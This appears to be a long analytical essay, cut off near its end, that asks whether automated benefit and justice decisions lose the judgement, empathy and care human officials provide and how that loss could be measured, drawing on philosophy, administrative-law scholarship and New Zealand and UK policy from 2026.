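# Is Something Lost When Automated Systems Replace Human Judgement and Care in Government, and How Could It Be Measured?

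## What could be lost when officials are replaced by automated systems

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about individuals that officials used to make alone. Welfare agencies use it to renew and suspend benefits, courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and child-protection services use it to rank reports of possible abuse. Some of this software only applies written rules, while some uses machine-learning models, which find statistical patterns in past cases and use them to score new ones.

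Automated systems replace officials to different degrees. In an automated decision, software decides the outcome and no official weighs the case. In decision support, software scores the case or recommends an outcome, but an official keeps the formal power to decide, including the power to override the recommendation. Governments defend both mainly on grounds of speed, cost and accuracy. Critics reply that officials brought judgement, empathy and care to these decisions, and that software brings none of them. These three qualities are easy to confuse, so an example helps to distinguish them.

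### One missed deadline

Suppose a claimant lives on a benefit and has to confirm her income and address once a year, this year by the 14th of the month. On the 9th, an ambulance takes her to hospital with sepsis, and she spends two weeks there without her phone or post. The agency's rule is to suspend payments to anyone who misses the deadline without a good reason.

A caseworker finds a woman's name on the list of people who have not replied. He sees that she has answered on time for six years, so he finds her silence odd and calls her. When she doesn't pick up, he tries the sister she once gave as a contact, learns that she has been in hospital, and extends the deadline. But with ninety names on the list and an hour left in the day, the same caseworker may suspend all ninety without breaking any rule, because he knows of no good reason for their silence.

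With decision support, software sorts the caseworker's ninety names and attaches a recommendation to each. The result depends heavily on what its designers built it to find. If they were looking for fraud, the woman's sudden silence may count against her, and the caseworker may accept the recommendation without opening her file. This tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is usually called automation bias. If they were looking for people whose silence is out of character, her name comes top of the list of people to ring. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already uses a model in roughly this second way. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, the model picks out child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in early. By the DWP's own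 estimate, this keeps a further 715 cases a month out of arrears.

In the fully automated version, the program finds no reply at midnight on the 14th, suspends the payments and sends a letter to her empty flat. She finds out when her rent payment fails. Her hospital stay is private information, a fact that an official can observe and the algorithm cannot. But it is private only because nobody has connected the program to hospital records. An agency that connected them, and could answer the privacy objections, might pause the deadline on the day of admission for every patient, including those whose caseworkers would never have had time to ring.

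Since 1 July 2026, New Zealand has used software to suspend two benefits for people raising someone else's child when the client does not answer a yearly review in time, under the Ministry of Social Development's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). The ministry has to give 20 working days' notice where it can, so an ordinary week away should cause few people to miss the deadline. A separate rule on medical certificates allows up to 40 extra working days for a good reason such as a bereavement. However, Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026) explains that clients must get in touch before their current medical cover runs out, which someone unconscious in hospital cannot do, even though they have a good reason.

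### Discretion, judgement, empathy and care

Discretion is the freedom a rule leaves an official to choose among several lawful outcomes. In the hospital case, the caseworker's discretion comes from the words "good reason". If the legislature removes those words, he has no discretion, however kind or clever he is.

Judgement is the ability to see which features of a particular case matter, and to decide well where no rule settles the answer. The caseworker has to notice for himself that silence from someone who has been punctual for six years is worth a phone call, because the rule doesn't cover this.

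Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's situation from their point of view, from affective empathy, which is sharing their feelings. A caseworker who can work out what it would be like to come home from hospital to an eviction notice has cognitive empathy. If the thought distresses him, he also has affective empathy.

Care is attending to a person's needs, taking responsibility for meeting them, and checking that they were met. This definition follows the political theorist Joan Tronto, who in *Moral Boundaries* (1993) treated care as a practice with several phases and not simply as a feeling. On her account, care would include both moving the deadline and ringing the following week to ask whether the money had arrived.

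An official can have one of these qualities without the others. Suppose the woman's stay stretches to several months. New Zealand pays a lower rate of benefit to long-term hospital patients, a provision that appears in New Zealand Legislation's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*. An official who keeps her on the full rate out of sympathy shows empathy but poor judgement, because she could have an overpayment to sort out when she is discharged. A colleague who has no discretion and must suspend the payments might still show care by ringing the ward, finding out which form will restart them, sending it there and checking that it came back. A third official might feel nothing for the woman, yet see at once that her silence is out of character and get the decision right.

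Replacing officials with automated systems can remove several different things. Discretion is granted by the rules, and a legislature can abolish it without automating anything. Judgement and empathy are capacities of whoever makes the decision, and officials vary widely in both. Care is work that takes staff time, and an office can stop providing it even if it keeps all its caseworkers.

### From street level to system level

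The standard account of frontline discretion comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public make policy, whatever their formal rank. Legislatures give them vague or conflicting goals, they have more cases than time, and their supervisors cannot watch each encounter. They therefore invent routines to manage their work, and together those routines become the policy that the public actually experiences. If most caseworkers in the invented agency ring before suspending, then ringing is the agency's policy, even though no minister adopted it and the same law would allow them not to ring.

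Lipsky's work offers at best weak support for keeping officials rather than replacing them with software, though it is sometimes cited for that purpose. The workers he described ration help by making people wait, favour the clients most likely to succeed, and sort people by stereotype. Caseworkers can use the same discretion to find out that a client is in hospital or to decide that she is probably lying.

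*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how computers changed this arrangement, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. In the older, street-level agency, an official handled the file. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, an official still handles it, but through a program that structures the questions and often the answer, which is roughly what decision support means here. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the program processes cases from start to finish. The remaining staff build and maintain the program, manage the flow of data, or deal with the public's questions and objections.

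Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moves to the people who turn the statute into code. These people decide once, for everyone and without meeting a claimant, how many days count as late, what counts as a reply and what follows from silence. Bovens and Zouridis saw a gain in this, because similar cases are treated alike and the official's mood no longer matters. They also worried about rigid results in unusual cases, and about designers making choices that parliaments and courts barely supervise. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Bureaucratic Silences* that public-sector algorithms often redistribute discretion among frontline workers, technical systems and managers rather than eliminate it.

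In New Zealand, part of this shift was made in the law. The old law let the Ministry of Social Development use its discretion to keep paying a caregiver for an 18-year-old who was still at school, and caregivers did not have to confirm this. Under the new law, software removes the child from the caregiver's benefit at 18 unless the caregiver confirms that the child is still dependent and in education. The ministry's disclosure statement for Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), noted that some processes could not be automated further without a change in the law, because the existing Act gave discretionary powers. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, tells clients that it automates only decisions that follow clear criteria and need no discretion. That may well be accurate, but in this case it is accurate partly because Parliament rewrote the rule.

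### Kinds of loss, and what to compare them with

An outcome loss occurs when people end up worse off, or an agency treats them less accurately or fairly, because a human no longer decides. In the hospital case, the outcome loss is the missed rent.

A relational loss is the absence of something people owe each other, such as a hearing or recognition, and it can occur even when the outcome is the same. Suppose the agency's software restores the woman's payments, with arrears, within a minute of her logging in from the ward. She has lost no money, but she might still complain that nobody at the agency considered her situation. Those who believe in a right to a human decision and those who do not disagree about whether anybody owed her that.

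Capacity loss is slower and happens when officials or citizens lose the skill, or the sense of responsibility, that good decisions need. Ten years later, the person who hears the woman's appeal may never have judged from scratch whether someone had a "good reason", and claimants may have stopped offering reasons because no one asks for them.

A study of one of these losses usually provides little evidence about the others. For example, a count of wrongful suspensions doesn't measure relational loss, and even a well-run one-year trial is too short to detect the decay of a skill.

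Any of these losses can also be gross, meaning that something valuable has gone, or net, meaning that the whole arrangement is worse than the one it replaced. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 200 claimants a year miss the deadline for a good reason. Caseworkers find 120 of them and wrongly suspend the other 80. Through clerical slips, they also wrongly cut the payments of 300 people who did reply. Software suspends all 200 but makes no clerical slips. The 120 people whom somebody would have rung now lose their money, which is a gross loss, but the total number of wrongful cuts falls from 380 to 200.

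Whether that is a net gain depends on how bad each kind of error is. The software spares 300 people a clerical cut but wrongly suspends 120 people in hospital, so it does more harm than good if a suspension in hospital is more than two and a half times as harmful as a clerical cut (300 divided by 120). That is quite possible, because a clerical cut may take a day to fix and a seriously ill person cannot complain. It is also unclear how to count a relational loss in this calculation.

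Governments often argue that automation brings a net gain because of what staff can do with the time it saves. A British minister claimed in December 2025, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025), that automated decisions improve accuracy, speed up delivery and free staff to support the people who need it most. New Zealand's ministry likewise expects its frontline staff to have more time for conversations about employment. Automating the routine renewals could therefore increase the amount of care in the system, but only if the staff are kept and spend the saved time this way.

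This is why the effect of automation has to be measured separately from the effects of other changes made at the same time. In *Maxim Institute report should be wake up call for Govt*, the PSA, New Zealand's largest trade union, attacks the new law together with the loss of 8,700 public-service jobs. The union is a party to that dispute, and its figure covers far more than benefit offices, but job cuts alongside automation would complicate measurement anywhere. If claimants fare worse after July 2026, a simple before-and-after comparison will not show whether software or short staffing was the cause.

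Changes in the rules also make it hard to isolate the effects of automation. The ministry's disclosure statement attributes all the savings from the bill's own policies, about NZ$20.5 million net over five years, to the change for children turning 18. Clerks could in principle have applied that rule by hand, and some families would still have lost money. Bad software is a further complication, as with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used an unlawful method to calculate debts it claimed welfare recipients owed. A clean test would hold the rule and the staff budget fixed and change only whether a person or an automated system applies the rule.

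It would also need to use officials as they are now as the baseline. Some caseworkers do ring the sister, but they should not be taken to represent the whole workforce. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* puts British benefit underpayments caused by official error at £1.2 billion in 2024-25, and overpayments from the same cause at £1 billion. Those totals do not separate hasty staff from flawed guidance or faulty computers, so they do not measure human error alone, but they do show that the existing service already makes large errors. The committee also reports that claimants missed out on about £3.7 billion because they had not told the department of a change in their circumstances, often a worsening disability, so it seems that officials do not typically notice a claimant's silence and ask about it.

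Officials also don't give everyone the same attention. Corrado Giulietti, Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos, in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2019), emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 local public offices in the United States, signing some with distinctively white names and others with distinctively black ones. The offices answered 72% of the emails with white names and almost 4 percentage points fewer of those with black names, and their replies to the black names were less often cordial. The gap is modest, and answering an email is different from deciding a claim. But cordiality is the sort of thing people fear losing when machines replace officials, and officials were already showing less of it to some of the public.

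Defenders of human decision-making can fairly reply that officials are hurried because governments chose to employ too few of them. If the money for a new system could instead pay for more caseworkers, the comparison should also include offices staffed with the extra caseworkers that money would actually hire.

### How far replacement has gone by 2026

Of the three countries considered here, New Zealand has gone furthest in authorising automated decisions by law. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency at the end of May, and New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) records Royal Assent on 4 June. The Act lets the ministry approve an automated system to make "any decision" under specified provisions, with safeguards. The ministry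 defines an automated decision as one without "substantial human involvement". The main provisions took effect on 1 July, with later start dates for the rule on children turning 18 (4 September) and the medical evidence rules (30 November). Despite the headlines about AI, the ministry says it is automating rules-based decisions and is not using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Clients can ask for a review, which a person will always carry out. The Privacy Commissioner's office welcomed the stronger safeguards but remained concerned that the power was so general.

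Britain and Canada offer more examples of software working alongside staff. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported in November 2026 that the DWP was testing a machine-learning model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme of accuracy checks on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department says that its staff will always decide the cases selected. The programme had reviewed over a million claims by March 2025, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so selection itself burdens many people whose claims are correct. According to a ministerial answer of 22 October in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly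 for fraud investigation". The answer does not mention the trial, but is consistent with it if the model only selects claims for an accuracy check. Canada's federal register, first published in November 2025, lists 409 AI systems, and Das and colleagues found that 86% of them were for internal use. This suggests that far more of them are tools for staff than substitutes for staff, but the register counts systems, not decisions, and a single program that renews or suspends benefits can decide more cases than hundreds of office tools. Das and colleagues also found that the register's entries systematically obscure the human discretion needed to run the systems, so it is a poor guide to how much judgement officials still exercise.

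## Arguments that human judgement, empathy and care make decisions better

Some critics of automation argue that officials reach better results than software. They say an official can see when a general rule gives the wrong answer, forgive ordinary mistakes on forms, and find out what a person needs and check that she gets it. If they are right, people end up worse off when software replaces officials, and evidence could confirm or refute that. A different kind of argument is that the state owes people recognition from another human being even if the outcome is identical.

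### Judgement

Aristotle made an early version of the argument for human judgement in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He wrote that all law is universal, but that on some matters no universal statement is always correct. Legislators therefore write laws that are right in most cases, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong. He thought the fault lay in the irregularity of human affairs, not in the law or the legislator. When a case arises that the legislator did not foresee, he argued, someone should correct the law and "say what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". He called this correction equity, and compared it to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

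The legislature in the hospital example presumably set its deadline to find claimants who had moved away, started earning or died. It probably did not want to cut off a woman who could not open her post because she had sepsis. So on Aristotle's account, the caseworker who extends her deadline is carrying out the law's purpose rather than doing her a favour. By the same reasoning, if the legislature has considered a type of case and chosen a harsh result, an official who softens it is disobeying the law. In New Zealand, for instance, a caseworker could not appeal to equity to keep paying every caregiver who forgets to confirm that an 18-year-old is still at school, because Parliament foresaw that situation and legislated for it.

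To turn this into an argument against automation, critics need some further premises:

1. Every general rule gives the wrong result in some cases that its makers did not foresee.
2. Correcting the rule takes judgement.
3. Nobody can write judgement down as a set of rules.
4. Software can only follow rules that somebody has written down.
5. Therefore software cannot make the corrections, and some people get the wrong result because no official is there to make them.

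*Virtue and Reason* (1979), by the philosopher John McDowell, is the best-known defence of the idea that nobody can write judgement down as a set of rules. McDowell's example is a kind person, who pays attention to other people's feelings. Sometimes sparing a person's feelings would be wrong, because somebody else has a right that matters more. To be reliably kind she must recognise those occasions too, and McDowell thinks nobody could list them in advance. However careful the list, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike her as wrong. She acts instead on the fact that stands out to her as the one that matters. For example, she sees that a friend is in trouble and misses a party to talk to him. In the benefits office, the fact that stands out is the woman's six years of punctual replies.

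Much government software follows written rules, so the argument applies to it directly. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to build moral reasoning into software, points out that if a machine must follow a rule strictly, its programmers have to amend the rule for every exception, until it becomes extremely long. Rules can also conflict, and are difficult to rank in advance. An agency could add "unless the claimant is in hospital" to its program after the first complaint, then "or in custody", then "or caring for a dying parent", but each time somebody would have to suffer a wrong result before the programmers heard about it.

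The argument is much weaker against machine-learning models, because nobody writes their rules. A training procedure adjusts the model until its answers match those recorded in past cases. Aristotle himself thought that young people lacked practical wisdom because it comes from experience of particular cases. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) takes this to mean that engineers cannot program practical wisdom into a machine but a machine might learn it, and *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) connects the same passage with machine learning. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes an early attempt, a model called Delphi that learned moral judgements from people's examples rather than from a list of principles.

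McDowell holds that pupils learn to judge new moral cases from a few examples and some discussion of why those answers were right, and he denies that they work out a formula without realising it. This further weakens the critic's case, because if people can judge without a formula, the lack of one cannot be what rules out machines.

A trained model is a long list of numbers and instructions, so a critic could say that it still follows rules, but only in the sense that almost anything does. *Virtues and rules* argues that even philosophers who reject general moral principles must accept very fine-grained ones, since a reason that holds in one exact set of circumstances holds for anybody in those circumstances. McDowell argues that people cannot write down a rule that they could then apply mechanically. A machine with billions of adjustable numbers might still approximate a rule that nobody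 can read.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to give a more technical argument that machines that infer their principles from examples still cannot reason morally as people do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Passamonti argues that moral reasoning has the same limit. Even if he is right, it seems to follow only that no machine can settle every moral question, which officials cannot do either. A benefits agency needs answers to a narrow set of questions by the end of the month, and its engineers can have the program pass a case to a person if it finds no answer within a minute.

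A better reply can start from an example that McDowell's paper takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the series correctly up to 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both his rule and the teacher's. McDowell argues that most people apply rules in the same way because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what, and that a few examples are enough to teach a pupil only because he shares this background with his teacher. A model trained only on case files may not share it. It could match experienced caseworkers' judgements on a hundred thousand ordinary files, then mistake a transfer to a rehabilitation clinic for a move abroad, because both appear in the file as a new address followed by no further contact.

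This reply replaces the claim that machines cannot exercise judgement with a claim researchers can test, about how reliable machines are in unusual cases. Large language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have at least a record of the shared background McDowell describes, although a record may not be enough. Officials don't always share that background with claimants either. A healthy 25-year-old caseworker may need someone to explain why a person recovering from sepsis would forget a form.

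A model trained on an agency's own records learns what officials usually did, but equity requires deciding an unforeseen case as the legislator would have wanted. If hurried caseworkers suspended nearly everyone who missed the deadline, the model will learn to do the same, and will treat the few cases where a phone call prevented a suspension as random exceptions. Developers could instead train it on a smaller set of decisions checked by experienced reviewers, but the judgement would still come from the reviewers.

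Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing, according to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his 1976 book of that name. Deciding is a computation that someone can ultimately program. Choosing comes from judgement, which can include emotions and other non-mathematical factors. The midnight suspension is a decision in this sense, and the caseworker's extension is a choice. Weizenbaum concluded that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom.

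*The Limits of Computation* notes that Weizenbaum's limit concerns what people ought to ask computers to do. A machine that handled hard cases as well as the best officials would not refute him. Only his reason for the limit, that computers lack compassion and wisdom, can be tested, because that lack should show up somewhere in the results. If it never does, his position rests only on a view about what people are owed.

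Weizenbaum also feared that computers strengthen an existing tendency to see society in mechanistic terms, and New Zealand's experience partly supports this concern. Parliament replaced the discretion that hindered automation with a rule that left no choices to make, so nobody had to show that a machine could choose well.

### Empathy

Aristotle was concerned with rules that misfire. Ranchordás (2022), in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, is more concerned with the mistakes people make in following rules that are otherwise reasonable. Her argument has four steps:

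1. Everyone makes honest mistakes with forms and deadlines, and people who are ill, old, very poor or unused to computers make more of them.
2. Officials who understood a claimant's situation sometimes forgave these mistakes.
3. Automated systems often apply the rule whatever the claimant's circumstances.
4. So automation takes rights away from the people who already found it hardest to use them.

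Ranchordás uses "empathy" to mean the ability to understand a situation from several people's perspectives, which is close to cognitive empathy. One of her examples resembles the hospital case. In *Henderson v. Shinseki* (2011), a Korean War veteran with a mental illness had appealed against a refusal of benefits 15 days after the 120-day deadline. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that courts did not have to enforce the deadline rigidly, because the veterans' system is supposed to give claimants the benefit of the doubt. The result was humane, but the justices reached it by reasoning about the scheme's purpose, much as Aristotle recommended, and it isn't clear that anyone's empathy was needed.

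The hardest part of the argument to establish is how often officials forgave mistakes. Ranchordás herself calls their empathy occasional, and she accepts that human decision-makers can be inflexible and unwilling to listen. Automation could do a lot of harm if officials forgave half of all missed deadlines, but it removed very little if they forgave one in fifty.

Legislatures can also build forgiveness into the rules. In 2018 the French legislature gave people the right to make a first mistake when dealing with the administration. A program can easily check whether a mistake is someone's first, but less easily whether it was honest. Estonia has gone further and removed some of the chances to make mistakes. The state already knows when a child is born, so it sends the parents a proposal for the benefits they are entitled to, which they only have to confirm.

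Ranchordás discusses both measures with some approval but doubts that larger, more varied countries could easily copy Estonia. She also wants officials to consider cases of severe illness, extreme poverty and other crises individually. They might give the person more time, hold another hearing, or make the agency prove its automated system's findings. Overall, her argument supports better software for predictable mistakes and human attention for the rest.

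Cary Coglianese, an American professor of administrative law, proposes a similar division of labour, though he views automation more favourably. In The Regulatory Review's *Building Empathy Into an Automated State*, he accepts that automated decisions may prove fairer, faster and more consistent than human ones, but worries that an automated state could lack feeling "even more than sterile bureaucratic processes do today". This hardly matters when someone is reserving a campsite, but when a decision seriously affects a person's wellbeing, he thinks the agency should give her the chance to talk to somebody who listens and expresses concern. He suggests that courts consider a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision, which he rejects because it would risk bringing back all the flaws of human decision-making.

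Coglianese shares governments' hope that automation will free officials to spend more time with the public, and there seems to be plenty of room for them to do so. The Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit, and the IBM Center for The Business of Government have reported that US federal employees spend on average only 2% of their time, or less than an hour a week, communicating with customers and other people outside their agencies. That average presumably includes many people whose jobs never involve the public. Still, if agencies kept their staff, and automation gave each employee two more hours a week for the public, contact time would more than triple.

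His proposal also separates the person who listens from the system that decides. Suppose the woman in hospital finally reaches a sympathetic official with time to listen. The conversation gets her rent paid if he can reopen the suspension or enter her hospital stay in a field that the software acts on. If he can only sympathise, she still loses the money. A right to empathy therefore improves outcomes only if what the official hears can change the decision. Otherwise its value has to lie in the conversation itself.

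The psychologist Paul Bloom questions whether more empathy would lead to better decisions. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares affective empathy to a spotlight because it picks out one person at a time and tends to favour people who are nearby, attractive or similar to oneself. He also argues that it is insensitive to numbers, since one identified child can move people more than a statistic about thousands.

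Bloom describes an experiment by the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues. Participants heard about a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. Those who first imagined how she felt were much more likely to move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. An official who spends his last free hour on the claimant with the most moving story may be making the same mistake.

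Ranchordás cites two studies with similar implications. One found that the empathy street-level officials showed often depended on citizens' attitude towards them, so a frightened claimant who shouts may get less of it than a calm one. In the other, judges with daughters voted in a more feminist direction on gender issues than judges who had only sons. That might improve decisions in those cases, but it also means a litigant's outcome may depend on her judge's family, which she can't control.

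Defenders of empathy can reply that Bloom attacks only affective empathy, whereas Ranchordás asks officials to understand claimants. Bloom prefers what he calls rational compassion, a concern for people's welfare that doesn't depend on feeling what they feel, and he agrees that understanding other people is useful. The reply answers much of his objection, but not all of it, because the two kinds of empathy are hard to separate in practice. In Batson's study, only asking participants to imagine how the girl felt made them favour her.

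The harm partiality does also depends on what the official is handing out. The girl on the waiting list can move up only if another child moves down, but a caseworker can extend a deadline for a woman in hospital without taking the extension from anyone else. Bloom's criticism is therefore most serious for council housing, transplant lists and other queues, and for the official's own time, which is always limited.

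### Care

Understanding the woman's situation would not have paid her rent. Somebody also had to act on it, and the argument from care is about that work:

1. People who depend on the state often have needs that their applications don't mention.
2. To meet such a need, someone has to notice it, take responsibility for it, do the work and check the result.
3. Officials do some of this around the formal decision, usually without recording it.
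4. An agency that automates the decision and lets the officials go therefore loses this work as well, even if the software decides every claim correctly.

An agency that counts only errors in deciding claims could accurately report that its software makes fewer errors than its caseworkers did, even while its claimants are doing worse.

In *Moral Boundaries*, Joan Tronto divides care into four phases, which she developed with Berenice Fisher. The first, "caring about", is noticing that somebody has a need. Software can do this at least partly, by checking every file for an unusual lack of contact, which a caseworker with ninety files and an hour left cannot do. But such software finds only the needs that its designers programmed it to look for or that appear in its data, while a caseworker who rings about a missed deadline may learn that the claimant's mother has died.

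Tronto uses "taking care of" to mean accepting responsibility for a need and working out how to respond. Software can pause a suspension and put the case on somebody's list, but it cannot be answerable if nothing happens, so an official or the agency has to be. If responsibility is unclear, three teams could receive the same alert and each assume another is handling it.

"Care-giving" means directly meeting the need. Software can extend a deadline or restore a payment faster than any official, but it can't sit by the woman's bed and help her with a form. Tronto thought that giving money was closer to taking care of someone than to care-giving, because someone still has to turn the money into meals and clean sheets. By that standard, benefits offices have never done much care-giving, so automation takes less of it away from them than it would from a child-protection service, where workers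 visit families at home.

In the fourth phase, "care-receiving", the response of the person who received the care shows whether it worked. Software can confirm that the payment reached the woman's account and send a message asking her whether everything is now in order. But a person who was too ill to answer the yearly review may also be too ill to answer that message, and a missing reply wouldn't show whether the care had worked. The program could request a visit whenever there is no reply, but the visits would need funding.

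Software can do parts of all four phases, and the argument from care is strongest where a need is unforeseen or physical, or where the person cannot speak up for herself. Whether officials provide care in those situations is a separate question.

The classic objection to care in public offices comes from the sociologist Max Weber. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he described the ideal official as working *sine ira et studio*, without hatred or passion, and without regard for persons. He thought bureaucracy developed more perfectly the more it excluded love, hatred and other personal feelings from official business. Weber was partly describing how modern states worked, but his account also explains why someone might want them to work that way. A ruler who governs through friends and favourites treats people according to whom they know, while Weber's official gives them what the rules prescribe,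 even if he dislikes their accent. The racial gap in American public offices' replies to emails suggests that real officials fall short of this ideal.

Software comes closer to Weber's ideal than any official could. Weber partly foresaw this when he mentioned the idea of the judge as an automaton that takes in files and fees and produces a verdict with reasons. He suggested that jurists angrily rejected the comparison perhaps because a consistently bureaucratic legal system does tend that way.

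Defenders of care can accept most of this. Tronto herself warned that care could become paternalistic or favour people close to the carer. But care doesn't have to be personal in the sense that worried Weber. An agency could require its staff to ring every claimant who misses the deadline, and an impersonal official could carry out that instruction. The obstacle is time, since ninety ten-minute calls take 15 hours. The caseworker with one hour left can ring only six people, and he may favour those whose names he recognises.

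### Noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), explain why this should worry people even if the caseworker has no favourites and picks the six at random. They define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. Part of it arises because some officials are harsher than others overall. Another part comes from individual quirks, such as a generally lenient judge being severe with shoplifters. The rest varies with the occasion, since the same judge may decide differently when tired.

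The book reports an exercise in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by nearly four years on the same case. Welfare decisions seem to vary in a similar way. In 2011, Syracuse University's Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse looked at the 15 most active judges in one US Social Security Administration office and found that the share of claims each judge granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%. Those judges heard different cases, but the cases probably didn't differ enough to explain that range.

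The case against discretion is that claimants in similar situations should get the same decision, but officials with discretion give them different ones for reasons unrelated to the claimants. One official may kindly extend a deadline for a claimant who was ill, while another refuses to extend it for someone just as ill. These differences don't average out into a fair system, because each claimant has to live with her own decision. Rule-based software doesn't have this noise, because it gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data, though a language model can have some, since its answer may change with the wording of the question. By this argument, replacing officials improves decisions unless they make up for their noise by being more accurate in some other way.

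The book expresses the last step as an equation. The average squared error of a set of judgements equals their bias squared plus their noise squared. Bias is how far off the judgements are on average, and noise is their standard deviation, or typical spread around their average.

Suppose an agency gives extra days to people who have been ill, and the right extension for a group of similar claimants is 20 days. Caseworkers give 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days, so their average squared error is 0² + 10², or 100. Software gives everyone 13 days, so its bias is 7 days, its noise is zero and its average squared error is 7² + 0², or 49. By this measure, the software is better, even though it gives every claimant too few days.

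However, the example assumes that the claimants are alike. Suppose they look the same in the agency's data, but one has recovered fully and another still cannot climb stairs, so the right extension varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 12 days around the same average. The software's average squared error rises to 7² + 12², or 193. Caseworkers who find out about these differences, and are otherwise as erratic as before, still have an average squared error of 100. They do better than the software whenever the hidden differences between claimants have a standard deviation of more than about 7 days, which is √(100 − 49). This is a statistical version of Aristotle's point about general rules, and it means that giving two people the same extension because their files match does not treat them equally if their situations differ.

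The argument from noise also doesn't justify taking help away from some people just because others don't get it. In the earlier example, the software that suspended all 200 claimants with a good reason was consistent, but setting aside the caseworkers' clerical slips, it made 120 people worse off and nobody better off. The 80 people whom the caseworkers missed have a legitimate complaint, but they would want a phone call as the remedy. Where one person's gain is another's loss, as on a waiting list, unequal treatment does direct harm and the argument applies fully.

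Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also recommend ways to reduce noise without software, such as guidelines, structured assessments and averaging several independent judgements. Averaging four judgements halves the noise. In the simpler example, the average of four caseworkers' separate judgements would have a standard deviation of 5 days and an average squared error of 25, which is lower than the software's, though at four times the staff cost. Because errors vary between officials, a claimant who gets an unusually harsh official may also do better with a different one on appeal, whereas a program that is wrong about her will be wrong again if she reapplies with the same facts.

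### What each argument predicts

If the argument from judgement is right, officials who override the software's recommendations should be right more often than the software, especially in unusual cases. Their advantage should remain when the software has the same facts. If officials do better only because they phoned a relative and learned something that wasn't in the software's data, their advantage comes from extra information rather than judgement. If models trained on better examples gradually close the remaining gap, officials' judgement was valuable but a machine could learn it.

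If Ranchordás is right about empathy, more eligible people are likely to lose benefits over missed deadlines and incomplete forms after an agency replaces its officials with software, especially people who are ill, old or poor. The agency could test whether empathy itself was needed by having the software forgive first mistakes automatically. If the losses fell back to their old level, leniency would have been enough. If Bloom is right, encouraging officials to imagine how claimants feel is likely to shift help towards people who are articulate or similar to the officials, without matching help to need any better. Coglianese's suggestion about freed time is the easiest to check, because agencies can count the hours their staff spend with the public before and after automation.

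If the argument from care is right, replacing caseworkers causes harm that agencies' own decision records would miss. Rent arrears, evictions and unclaimed entitlements should rise after caseworkers leave, even where decisions about claims are as accurate as before. They should rise much less where agencies automated the calculations but kept staff to follow up. If there is no difference between the two kinds of agency, the caseworkers probably weren't doing much follow-up before they left.

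If Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein are right, officials who independently judge the same file should disagree widely, and their disagreements should have little to do with the claimants. A researcher can test the first claim fairly easily by giving copies of one file to twenty officials. The second is harder to test because an official with only a copy of a file cannot make enquiries, such as phoning the claimant's sister. A fair test would let officials investigate as they normally do, then compare their decisions with what really happened to each claimant. If officials mostly kept paying people who had been in hospital and suspended payments to people who had moved away, much of the apparent noise was a response to real differences between claimants.

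## Arguments that people are owed a human decision even when a machine decides as well

Suppose a government replaces a good official with a machine that reaches the same decision in every case, using the same facts, making the same exceptions and giving the same reasons. Nobody loses money or liberty because of the change, so anyone who still objects needs a reason other than worse results.

Something can be missing even when the result is the same. If a man has his phone write and send an apology to his sister, he hasn't apologised to her, even if the words are exactly the ones he would have chosen. But if a machine analyses her blood sample as accurately as a technician would, she has lost nothing. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether official decisions are more like the apology or the blood test. The answer may vary with the decision, so it helps to keep three in mind: a £70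 parking fine, the refusal of a disability benefit, and a life sentence for murder.

People who believe in a relational loss think the state has failed a claimant when a machine refuses her, even if she isn't upset. If she is upset, her distress is a separate outcome, which an agency could measure and perhaps reduce.

### Bearing the moral weight

Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), builds her argument on a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements, so people can earn more or less of it. Recognition respect means giving the fact that someone is a person proper weight in deciding what to do. A judge may have no esteem for a murderer but still owes him recognition respect, and can show it by listening to him before passing sentence.

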